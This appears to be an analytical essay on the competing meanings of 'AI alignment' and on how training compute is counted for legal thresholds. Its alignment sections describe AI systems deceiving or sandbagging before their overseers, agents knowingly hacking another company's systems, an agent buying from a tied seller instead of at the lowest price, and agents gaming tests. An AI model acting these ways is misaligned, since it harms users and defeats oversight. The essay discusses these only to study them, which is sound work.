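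Under task reliability, a system is aligned if it does what people want, and misaligned to the extent that it falls short of the best possible performance. Engineers use the word this way when they "align" a vision model by making its descriptions of images more accurate, or a language model by reducing hallucinations, the false statements that it presents as fact. This makes alignment hard to separate from capability, because a model that does more of what people ask becomes both more capable and more aligned. In this sense, the policy memo's claim that capability is rising faster than alignment makes sense only if models are gaining abilities that they don't reliably use when asked.

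Under social judiciousness, a system is misaligned if it creates or worsens harmful trends in society. A recommender system may maximise clicks as its designers wish, and so be aligned in the sense of task reliability, but still be misaligned in this sense because it leaves its users addicted or polarised. The evaluation also covers the people and institutions around the software, so the same model could be aligned in a hospital but misaligned in an advertising firm.

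Jha and colleagues separate two sources of such failures, biased or unrepresentative training data and malicious use, because the two need different remedies. Better data may fix a face recognition program that misidentifies darker-skinned people, but it would also make the program more effective if police used it against them.

Takeover avoidance concerns systems that steer the world towards some outcome. Researchers in this tradition argue that it is hard to write down everything people care about, so a system's actual target may differ from the one its developers intended. Most targets are easier to reach with more resources and less interference. A system smarter than its overseers would therefore have a reason to hide its target until they could no longer stop it, which researchers call deceptive alignment. If this is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of alignment. The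 systems that concern these researchers are more advanced than any they can study, so they use stand-ins, such as whether current models have consistent and acceptable preferences.

One recent event looks different under each concept. Großmann (2026) reports in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that METR classified OpenAI's agents' hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a "misalignment incident". The agents recognised that the attack was unintended and continued anyway. One said it did so because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it too. Under task reliability, the failure is that the agents departed from the developer's intention. Someone concerned with social judiciousness would also ask why the agents had the means to reach another company's systems. A researcher worried about takeover would be most concerned that the agents knowingly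 crossed the limits.

Jha and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete. For example, "bidirectional alignment", in which people also adapt to AI, does not fit neatly under any of the three.

### From future machines to chatbots

Großmann traces the concern behind alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that we should be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. According to Jha and colleagues, the earliest uses of "alignment" for this problem date from 2014 to 2016 and concern highly advanced future systems. They cite Soares and Fallenstein in 2014, Russell in 2015 and Yudkowsky in 2016. They date the full phrase "AI alignment" to around 2016, when it meant avoiding an AI takeover. Over the next few years, other academics and company researchers adopted the phrase and applied it more widely.

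People then began to use "alignment" in a more ordinary sense for chatbots. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, OpenAI observed that language models can produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and concluded that "these models are not aligned with their users". It addressed this with further training. Riedl and Desai (2025) describe the usual procedure in *AI Agents and the Law*. Developers first train the model on prompts paired with good responses. They then train a second program to predict how people would judge a response, and use its scores to make well-rated responses more likely. The common criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

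Developers call this procedure "alignment training", so "alignment", which once referred to an unsolved problem about future machines, now also refers to a routine step in making a product. An engineer may call a model aligned because it has had this training, but a researcher who uses the older sense would reply that a deceptive model could have the same training and afterwards look the same as an aligned one.

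Both senses, and others, are now in use. Jha and colleagues note that the EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" without distinguishing between them. An auditor could test a model for demographic bias when the concern was whether it could copy itself to other computers, or the reverse.

### When one kind of alignment harms another

Jha and colleagues argue that work which improves alignment in one sense can damage it in another. Their main example is hallucination. Researchers concerned with social judiciousness want fewer hallucinations because false statements spread, but those concerned with takeover may object because the same work can make a model more competent and more aware of its own situation. Such a model might be better at scheming against its overseers or at sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

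This example doesn't show that the two aims conflict. Two aims conflict if no system could satisfy both, and nothing rules out a truthful model that doesn't try to take control. Jha and colleagues compare the concepts to "red all over" and "green all over", and argue that no single ideal can unify two concepts if some intervention helps one and harms the other. Health is a counterexample, because running may strengthen the heart and damage a knee, yet a strong heart and a sound knee are both part of being healthy.

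The hallucination example shows how priorities can conflict, if its factual premise is true. Suppose a training method reduces the share of false answers from 10% to 4% but raises the share of tests on which a model hides an ability from 2% to 3%. Both researchers could accept these figures and still disagree about using the method, because they weigh the two harms differently or expect different things of future models. They might agree to use it if someone also found a way to detect hidden abilities. Even the objection Jha and colleagues describe applies only where specific countermeasures are missing.

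The figures in this example are invented, and Jha and colleagues offer no real ones. They leave for future research how much reducing hallucination adds to a model's capacity for scheming. The answer may depend on the method. Training a model to admit that it doesn't know adds fewer facts than connecting it to a better source, but it may teach the model more about its own limits.

The recommender system is a better example of conflicting aims. If the developer wants as many clicks as possible but users would be better off with fewer, a system that does its task more reliably makes the social result worse. Technical countermeasures can't remove that conflict as long as the developer wants to maximize clicks.

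Conflicts can also come from what people choose to check. "The system does only what we want" and "the system does nothing that we don't want" are logically equivalent, since each is the contrapositive of the other. But in practice, evaluators can test whether a system performs a given task much more easily than they can look for every way it might go wrong. Developers may therefore raise a model's mathematics scores without noticing that it also hallucinates more. Jha and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had higher hallucination rates than its GPT-4.5.

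One of the three objections they answer is that the disagreement is purely about values, or that a single broad concept covers everyone's concerns. They reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give it low priority must think it unlikely, which is a belief about facts. This is a good reply to the claim about values, though some people may think a takeover possible and still put present harms first. It is a weaker reply to the claim about a single broad concept, for the reason the health example suggests.

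Another objection is that the concepts rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some work serves all three, such as filtering harmful material out of training data or having outsiders evaluate models. They reply that evaluators still have to choose what to test, and say they have found no argument in the literature that the concepts broadly agree. But they haven't measured how often the concepts conflict.

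The last objection is that such claims need data. The reply is that researchers have to identify the conflicts before they can count them. That order is reasonable, but it leaves the thesis as an argument that conflicts can occur, without evidence of how serious they are.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists call the problem of agents who don't serve their employers the principal-agent problem, with the employer as the principal. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) describes three ways in which the principal may lack information. She may be unable to observe what the agent does, which is moral hazard. She may not know how able he is before she hires him, which is adverse selection. Or she may see that he did a bad job but be unable to prove it to a court, which is non-verifiability.

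In standard principal-agent theory, different aims are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to fail an employer. If the employer knew everything, she could write a contract that gave the agent enough incentive to do what she wants. An agent who shares her aims may still fail her if one of them lacks information that the other has.

LaCroix applies this framework to AI in what he calls a structural definition. A value alignment problem can arise when people delegate a task to an AI agent and the system's objective function (the formula it optimises) differs from their true objective, they and the system have different information, or both. In his view, an AI system has only the objective that people programmed, whereas an employee brings his own interests to the job. Because nobody can write that programmed objective completely, a mismatch can cause trouble by itself.

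A worked example shows how. A company gives an AI agent 100 minutes to repair a program. The agent spends m minutes making the program pass automatic tests and u minutes making the code easy to maintain. Suppose the value of the repair in dollars is

V = 6√m + 8√u

The best division is 36 minutes on the tests and 64 on maintainability, which makes the repair worth $100. The company can count passed tests but has no measure of maintainability, so it rewards the agent only for the tests. The agent then spends all 100 minutes on the tests, and the repair is worth $60. With no reward, an agent that divided its time equally would have produced a repair worth about $99.

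The loss of $40 grows if the agent becomes more capable. Suppose a new version works four times as fast, as if it had 400 minutes. Under the same reward it produces $120, when it could have produced $200. The company sees its output double and may not notice that the loss has doubled too. Because the economist measures both capability and alignment in dollars, he can give the memo's comparison of them a meaning that the engineer could not.

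He would also look for remedies in the contract. A reliable measure of maintainability would be worth up to $40 per repair to the company with the slower agent. The company could weaken the reward for passing tests, or make a second agent, with its own instructions, responsible for maintainability.

No contract covers every situation. LaCroix counts the theory of incomplete contracts among the economic ideas that alignment researchers already use. People manage with incomplete contracts because law and culture supply terms that nobody wrote down. A human programmer knows he shouldn't delete tests to pass them, even if his contract doesn't mention it. An AI agent may lack that background knowledge or fail to apply it. The theory suggests building AI systems that use the same laws and customs to fill gaps in their instructions.

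LaCroix's account also covers cases with more than one principal, and he uses predictive policing to show how their interests diverge. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but the software predicts arrests, which partly reflect where the police already patrol. More patrols lead to more arrests, which seem to justify more patrols. Großmann cites research by Ensign and colleagues showing that this loop can keep escalating even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. A police department that wants more arrests might consider the software well aligned, while the residents of a heavily patrolled district would not. LaCroix concludes that alignment is always relative to particular people and a matter of degree, and that institutions have to decide whose interests count.

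LaCroix's definition is broad. Almost everyone who delegates a task lacks some information, so his conditions are met in nearly every case. They are more useful for locating the source of a failure than for deciding whether a particular system is aligned. Researchers worried about AI takeover would also dispute the claim that AI systems have no aims beyond those programmed into them. Großmann describes "goal misgeneralization", in which a model works competently in a new setting but pursues a wrong goal that nobody specified. LaCroix treats such cases as a lack of information about the system, while these researchers would call them a conflict of aims.

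### Duties to the user and to the law

The lawyer found no legal standard in the memo's use of "alignment", but agency law deals with much the same problem. Riedl and Desai take its rules from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American law. An agent agrees to act on a principal's behalf and under her control. Since she can't specify everything, he has implied authority to do whatever he reasonably believes the task requires. If she asks him to send a document overnight for up to $100, he may choose the courier. If he spends $150 without authority, he may have to pay the extra $50.

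A human agent owes the person he acts for a duty of loyalty, which means that he must act for her benefit and not his own. Riedl and Desai imagine someone who asks an AI agent to buy an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets what she asked for at a price she accepted. If alignment means task reliability, judged against the developer's intentions, the purchase may even count as perfectly aligned. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai therefore distinguish loyalty from alignment.

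Riedl and Desai acknowledge that the comparison with human agents has limits. Software can't consent to act for anyone, and the threat of paying $50 doesn't deter it. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duties on the developer. A fiduciary is someone who has power over another person's important interests and has committed to using it for that person's good, as a trustee does. Lange argues that a developer makes this commitment by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it for months. The developer can change the assistant's behaviour or memory at any time, and the user can't check whether it does so in her interest.

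Developers would then owe duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties would be stricter for the maker of a companion chatbot than for the maker of an office assistant, because users confide more in the chatbot and depend on it more. A developer that trains an assistant to maximise the time people spend with it could breach its duty of loyalty even if no user comes to harm. Social judiciousness, by contrast, is assessed by looking for bad effects.

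Lange's argument extends existing law, and developers can object that their terms of service deny any such duty. He replies that fiduciary law typically recognises undertakings shown by conduct, even where a contract disavows them. It is unclear whether courts will treat a chatbot's friendly manner as an undertaking. The related proposal to treat digital services as "information fiduciaries" has met sustained opposition.

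Loyalty to a user also has a limit, because a principal can't authorise her agent to break the law. An AI agent aligned only with its user's instructions would try to empty a rival's bank account if the user told it to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey human laws. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that governments verify that agents obey the law, even when instructed not to, before entrusting them with power.

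*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider field that it calls legal alignment. This field would use legal rules as a target for AI behaviour, legal methods of interpretation to apply vague instructions, and legal institutions such as agency as models for design. The paper distinguishes legal alignment from regulation, which puts duties on the people who make and use AI. An agent could follow the law "as if" it were a human actor, whether or not the law applies to it. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act already contain a version of this idea, since both refer to conduct by a model that would be a crime such as theft or extortion if a human committed it.

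Law's advantage as an alignment target is that elected legislatures and public courts produced it, while companies write their own rules for their models. Kolt and colleagues treat it only as a lower bound, because lawful conduct can still be wrong. It can also be unclear which law applies, for example when an agent's user is in Germany, its server is in Ireland and its customer is in Texas. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the more basic problem that rules made by and for humans may be ineffective or inappropriate for superhuman agents, which might also come to shape the laws that govern them.

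### Why courts look at conduct

If an AI agent breaks into a bank, an engineer wants to know what it was optimising, while a court would first ask who owed a duty to the bank's customers and whether that person or company met it. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives one reason for the difference. Current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, so a rule based on intention might let everyone escape liability. Ayres and Balkin prefer objective standards. The law can presume that an actor intends the foreseeable results of its acts, require reasonable care, or impose strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault (Ayres and Balkin, Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). The people and organisations that use the technology then have to meet the standard.

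In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) would keep a larger role for intention. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, they argue that courts have never needed to look inside anyone's mind. Courts infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Under either approach, the evidence is mostly what happened and what people knew.

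Courts and engineers also work on different questions. A court usually decides who pays for an injury that has already happened, while an engineer has to predict what a system will do in situations that haven't occurred. Knowing the system's objective would help her, if she could discover it. The difference matters most for deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave. A court has nothing to judge in that case, but a researcher worried about takeover wants to find such a model. A regulator can bring the two approaches closer by requiring developers to test for deceptive alignment, so that a developer who skips the tests is at fault before any harm occurs.

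### Aligned and still unsafe

Safety engineers object to treating alignment as a kind of safety. Khlaaf classifies it as a system requirement, a statement of what a system must do to meet its stakeholders' needs. Engineers derive safety requirements separately, from the harm the system could cause.

She illustrates this with an automated car. The system requirement is to be in the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, driving at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. Suppose the car moves into the correct lane and the driver behind has to slow from 20 to 14 metres per second in two seconds, which means braking at 3 metres per second squared. The car has met the system requirement but broken the safety requirement.

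Task reliability takes the developers' intentions as its target, so a car that does what its developers intended counts as aligned even if it endangers the driver behind. This is a strong objection to the concept. The best reply is that other concepts of alignment already include harm to third parties. If the target is human values in general, the car isn't aligned. Developers could also add the safety requirement to the specification, and the car would then have to meet it as well as perform its original task.

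Khlaaf anticipates this reply. Even a specification meant to prevent harm can have unforeseen dangerous effects, so engineers still need to assess the risks and add safeguards. They can't identify the hazards just by defining "aligned" to include "safe". Her objection is therefore partly about words and partly about what work developers do before they release a system.

Several agents together can also produce a result that testing each one alone would miss. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow the written principles that Anthropic set for Claude. Organisations of these agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that neither this study nor similar ones established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The result therefore doesn't prove that aligned agents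 form misaligned groups, but it does support testing the group as well as its members.

### A target fixed in advance

Großmann raises a more basic objection, that alignment is ill-defined unless people fix its target in advance. Because intentions are hard to observe but easy to reconstruct afterwards, someone can say after almost any accident that nobody intended it and call the system misaligned. Misalignment can then be used to explain every failure after it happens, but not to predict failures.

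Großmann imagines an AI system in 2000 that invents the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. By the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system might reasonably count as aligned. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based on consequences would classify it as misaligned in retrospect, although nothing about the system had changed. It is also unclear how long to wait before judging. Großmann compares this with negligence law, which judges an act by what people could have known at the time, so a surgeon who took every reasonable precaution isn't negligent just because the patient died.

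The target of alignment is hard to define because people disagree about what it should be, and even a single user's wishes may be hard to infer from her behaviour. The target can also change over time, possibly because of the system itself. For example, if years of talking to AI assistants make people more willing to let machines decide things, an assistant that makes more decisions for them will match their values better than it did at the start, partly because it changed those values.

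Gabriel and Keeling offer the best reply that Großmann considers. They would align AI with principles that a fair process produces rather than with one fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one set is correct, but says it moves the problem to defining a fair process. That may still be progress, because societies have more experience of agreeing on procedures than on values. Kolt and colleagues make a similar case for law. Legislatures and courts give people who disagree a way to settle on a rule, and the rule is public before anyone acts on it.

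The comparison with negligence also supports a weaker conclusion than the one Großmann draws. Negligence law settles in advance that courts judge conduct by what a reasonable person could have known, but it doesn't list every precaution. They apply "reasonable care" to machines that didn't exist when judges first used the phrase. Alignment could work the same way, with a standard that leaves details open and rules out hindsight. An evaluator would still have to record whose standard she used and on what date. The date matters because a model trained to follow last year's law may comply with it perfectly and still break the law that replaced it.

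## What counts as compute

Unlike capability and alignment, compute has units, but people use the word for four quantities with different units. It can mean the number of operations a computer performs, the speed at which it performs them, the chips that do the work, or what the work costs. If a company runs the same chips for twice as long, it doubles its compute measured in operations, but not in chips or speed.

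### Operations, speed, chips and money

A FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs each second, so the two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. Engineers often write "FLOPS" for speed, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's client update, uses it for a total number of operations.

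Suppose that Heron, the invented model that finds security flaws, needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its developer used 3,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and ran them at 40% of that peak. The run took 87 days and 6.25 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 per chip-hour cost $12.5 million. Buying them at $30,000 each would have cost $90 million.

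| Sense | Heron's pretraining | Who tends to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | computer scientists who study training; lawmakers who set thresholds |
| Speed | 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, 1.2 × 10^18 in practice | engineers who design data centres |
| Chips | 3,000 | company planners; officials who control exports |
| Money | $12.5 million in rent, or $90 million to buy | economists and investors |

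Computer scientists mostly count operations because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds compute and data. Lawyers encounter several senses of the word. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on computer clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that peak speed would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of it.

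Economists treat compute both as an input a firm pays for and as capital, a stock of equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. The two prices in Heron's case are connected. An owner's yearly cost for a chip is its price times the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which the chip loses value. With interest at 8% and a loss of 30% a year, a $30,000 chip costs its owner $11,400 a year. If the chip is in use 65% of the time, that comes to $2.00 per hour of use, before electricity. So an economist who hears that a company "spent $90 million on compute" will ask how much of the chips' useful life the project used up.

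A developer can also replace one input with another. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of training data. Machine-generated data is cheap but takes many operations, while data written by people is expensive and takes none. A developer can therefore stay under a limit on operations by hiring writers, or under a limit on cost by generating text. They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the legal duties. A fixed cost threshold would also allow more compute as chips improve. If the price of an operation halves, $100 million buys twice as many operations.

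### Two ways to estimate training compute

Nobody counts the operations in a training run one by one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate them, one from the model's design and one from the chips. For a typical large language model, the estimate from the design is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the steps of training. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter for every token. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Heron has 10^11 parameters and trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

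A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. In the European Commission's calculations for several small models, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 600 million took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer used about eleven times as much text.

The estimate from the chips is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the utilisation, the fraction of that peak the chips reach on average. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reports 370,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s. Assuming a utilisation of 50%, the answer is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips had really run at 35%, it would be about 4.6 × 10^23.

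The two methods disagree partly because utilisation is often a guess and partly because of recomputation. To save memory, developers often discard the intermediate results of a prediction and calculate them again when they adjust the parameters. If Heron's developer repeated the whole prediction step, the chips performed eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. Counting every operation would then give a total of 1.2 × 10^25, while the formula would still give 9 × 10^24.

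Some designs don't fit the formula. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a "mixture of experts" that uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives the right figure, 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, with only the active parameters, but gives 6.0 × 10^25, eighteen times as much, with all of them. The Commission restricts the formula to "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token, but someone who took the formula from a summary could easily miss that.

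Chips also run faster with less precise numbers. DeepSeek's chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did much of the training in 8 bits, so the choice of H can double the estimate unless U changes to match. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, as does the May 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. This makes totals easier to compare, although an economist would object that an 8-bit operation costs about half as much as a 16-bit one.

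The European Commission accepts any method that a provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. The Frontier Model Forum says only that developers may leave out small items if together they change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues also list checking one method against the other as a way for outsiders to verify a developer's declared figure.

### Which operations to include

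The amount of compute attributed to a model depends on what is counted, however accurately it is measured, because developers do a lot of computing besides the main training run. They generate synthetic data, which is text or other material that one model produces for training another. In distillation, they train a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is trained to make high-scoring attempts more likely, often with a separate "reward model" doing the scoring. Developers also train versions they later discard.

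| Computing used for | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission, for the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | no rule | include, unless someone else released it free | include if not public, with discarded samples; leave out if public |
| Training a teacher model | no rule | include, with the same exception | leave out |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | leave out | include | leave out if only people learned from them |
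| Recomputation | leave out | include | leave out |
| Reinforcement learning | no rule | include, unless it only reduces risk | include changes to the model; leave out training of reward models |

The Frontier Model Forum argues that recomputation saves memory by repeating calculations and does not make the model more capable. This is convincing if the compute count is a proxy for capability, since the developer would have got the same model by storing the results. The Forum's argument that nothing from discarded versions goes into the final model is weaker. A developer who trains ten versions and keeps the best one has a better model because of the other nine, even though it contains none of their parameters.

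Casper and colleagues are more worried about evasion. They argue that developers will move their computing into any activity a rule exempts, so all the compute used on a project should count. They would exempt only work that does nothing but reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, because otherwise a developer near a threshold would have a reason to skip it. Developers would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that others could audit. The resulting total is closer to a record of effort than to a measure of what the final model can do, and Casper and colleagues disagree with the Forum partly because they want the number for different purposes.

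In their report for the Commission's research centre, Erben and colleagues recommend counting by default all computation that directly contributes to changes in the deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions based on clear criteria. On its own, that test includes reinforcement learning and leaves out abandoned versions. They also say that the EU AI Act's phrase "cumulative compute" needs clarifying. Because training methods change so fast, they say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier. They found that DeepSeek was the only company making specialised reasoning models that had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

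The Commission's guidelines define "training compute" in two ways, so a developer could correctly give two figures for the same model. For a model without systemic risk, it is the computing that directly contributes to changes in the parameters. For deciding whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative total, which as a general rule should include everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

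Some of the exceptions are hard to reconcile with that general rule. A good reward model makes reinforcement learning work better, so training one contributes to capabilities, yet the European Commission doesn't count the compute used to train it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote in an essay with Google DeepMind staff that OpenAI researchers credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Distillation raises the same problem. By Epoch's account, an early student model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher.

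The guidelines may also leave a gap for public data. They exempt publicly accessible synthetic data, whoever published it, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. A developer could therefore generate a dataset, post it online and leave it out of the count. Casper and colleagues anticipate this and would exempt only free resources from other people. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the developer itself had released recently, for instance in the six months before it began work on the model.

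### Heron and the European threshold

Heron's pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning added 0.5 × 10^24. The total of 9.5 × 10^24 is just under 10^25, the threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

But 2 × 10^12 of Heron's training tokens were synthetic, and a larger model with 4 × 10^11 parameters wrote them. Writing text takes only the prediction step, so the cost is two operations per parameter and token:

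2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP

With this included, Heron comes to 1.11 × 10^25 and is over the threshold.

| What the developer includes | Total FLOP | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9.5 × 10^24 | no |
| The same, plus the synthetic data | 1.11 × 10^25 | yes |
| The same, plus recomputation in pretraining | 1.41 × 10^25 | yes |

Under the Commission's rule, the total is 1.11 × 10^25 if the developer kept its synthetic data private and 9.5 × 10^24 if anyone can download the data. The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data, so a developer who followed it could defend either total. Casper and colleagues would also include recomputation and any versions of Heron that the developer discarded.

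Discarded samples can affect the total more than all of this. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. If Heron's developer also kept only one sample in ten, the synthetic data took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the pretraining, and Heron's total without recomputation is 2.55 × 10^25 FLOP.

The permitted error of 30% is larger than the gap between the first two totals. If a developer reports 9.5 × 10^24, the true figure could be as high as 1.24 × 10^25. Heron could still cross the threshold after release, because the guidelines treat all later development by the same provider as part of the same model. Another 0.6 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning would bring even the lowest total to 1.01 × 10^25.

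### DeepSeek's $6 million

DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 gives a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Casper and colleagues call this count myopic. They say that V3's development relied heavily on distillation from R1, a more powerful DeepSeek model, and that the figure omits the cost of training R1. They conclude that the actual costs behind V3 were much greater than $6 million.

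DeepSeek's papers only partly support this. The V3 report confirms that the company used an internal R1 model to produce examples of reasoning for V3. But it did so in post-training, which took about 5,000 chip-hours, while pretraining took 2.664 million, or 96% of the total. The R1 paper, published a month later, says that DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3's base model, which is V3 as it stood after pretraining. Adding all the compute used for that R1 to V3's total would therefore count the same pretraining twice.

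DeepSeek had not published R1's cost when Casper and colleagues wrote. It later put the extra training at $294,000, about 5% of the figure for V3, in a version of the R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025. The internal teacher may have been a different version of R1 with a different cost. But if it cost about the same, the teacher is a poor explanation for a total far above $6 million.

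The broader criticism is better supported. According to the V3 report, the $5.576 million covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. Casper and colleagues would include the computing for that work. Their definition of development excludes staff and hardware purchases, which an economist would also want to count. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost $61 million at the $30,000 each assumed for Heron's chips.

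Much of this dispute is verbal. The $5.576 million is what it would cost to rent chips for the official training. It isn't an estimate of what a rival would need to spend to develop such a model from nothing. The remaining factual question is how much DeepSeek spent on the earlier research, which the published papers don't report.

### Thresholds in law

Lawmakers use compute because a developer can estimate it before training. The European Commission adds that compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, so a single threshold can cover both. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities.

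European law has three compute thresholds. The lowest, 10^23 FLOP of training compute, helps to decide whether a model is "general-purpose", which brings duties to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text, so a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. The threshold is only indicative and comes from the Commission's guidelines, not the Act. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission had first proposed 10^22. The smaller models behind that figure came from academic groups and other non-commercial researchers, according to a footnote, and so did not represent the models the Act should cover.

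The Act itself sets the 10^25 threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to remove a model from the category, because in its view the risks still exist and the provider must keep managing them.

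In Europe, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This answers the legal question of whose operations count. The European Commission explains in its answers to common questions that most companies that adapt models will stay below this threshold, and that those that pass it only have to document their own changes.

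The rule gives an odd result when the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it. Suppose Heron's total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and it has no systemic risk. A company that knows this can use up to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP on a modification before it becomes a provider. If the company can't find out or estimate the total, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, which is 95 times lower.

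California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Unlike the European guidelines, the statute explicitly mentions reinforcement learning, but it doesn't mention synthetic data. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue.

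New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered models that used 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model using more than $5 million in compute. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and the same revenue figure.

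| Law | Threshold | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10^23 FLOP | whether a model is probably general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | whether the law presumes high-impact capabilities |
| EU guidelines | one third of the original compute | whether a company that modifies a model becomes its provider |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | whether a model is a frontier model |
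| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 10^26 operations | whether a model is a frontier model |

Heron, at 1.11 × 10^25, would fall under the strictest European rules for models but would not be a frontier model under either American state's law. No one can check a claim such as "Heron is above the compute threshold" without knowing which law and counting rule it refers to.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the EU's July 2026 amendments to the Act do not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models.

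Pressure to raise the 10^25 threshold has lasted more than a year. Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission can change the figure itself through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. LexisNexis reported in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months.

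### Compute as a proxy for capability

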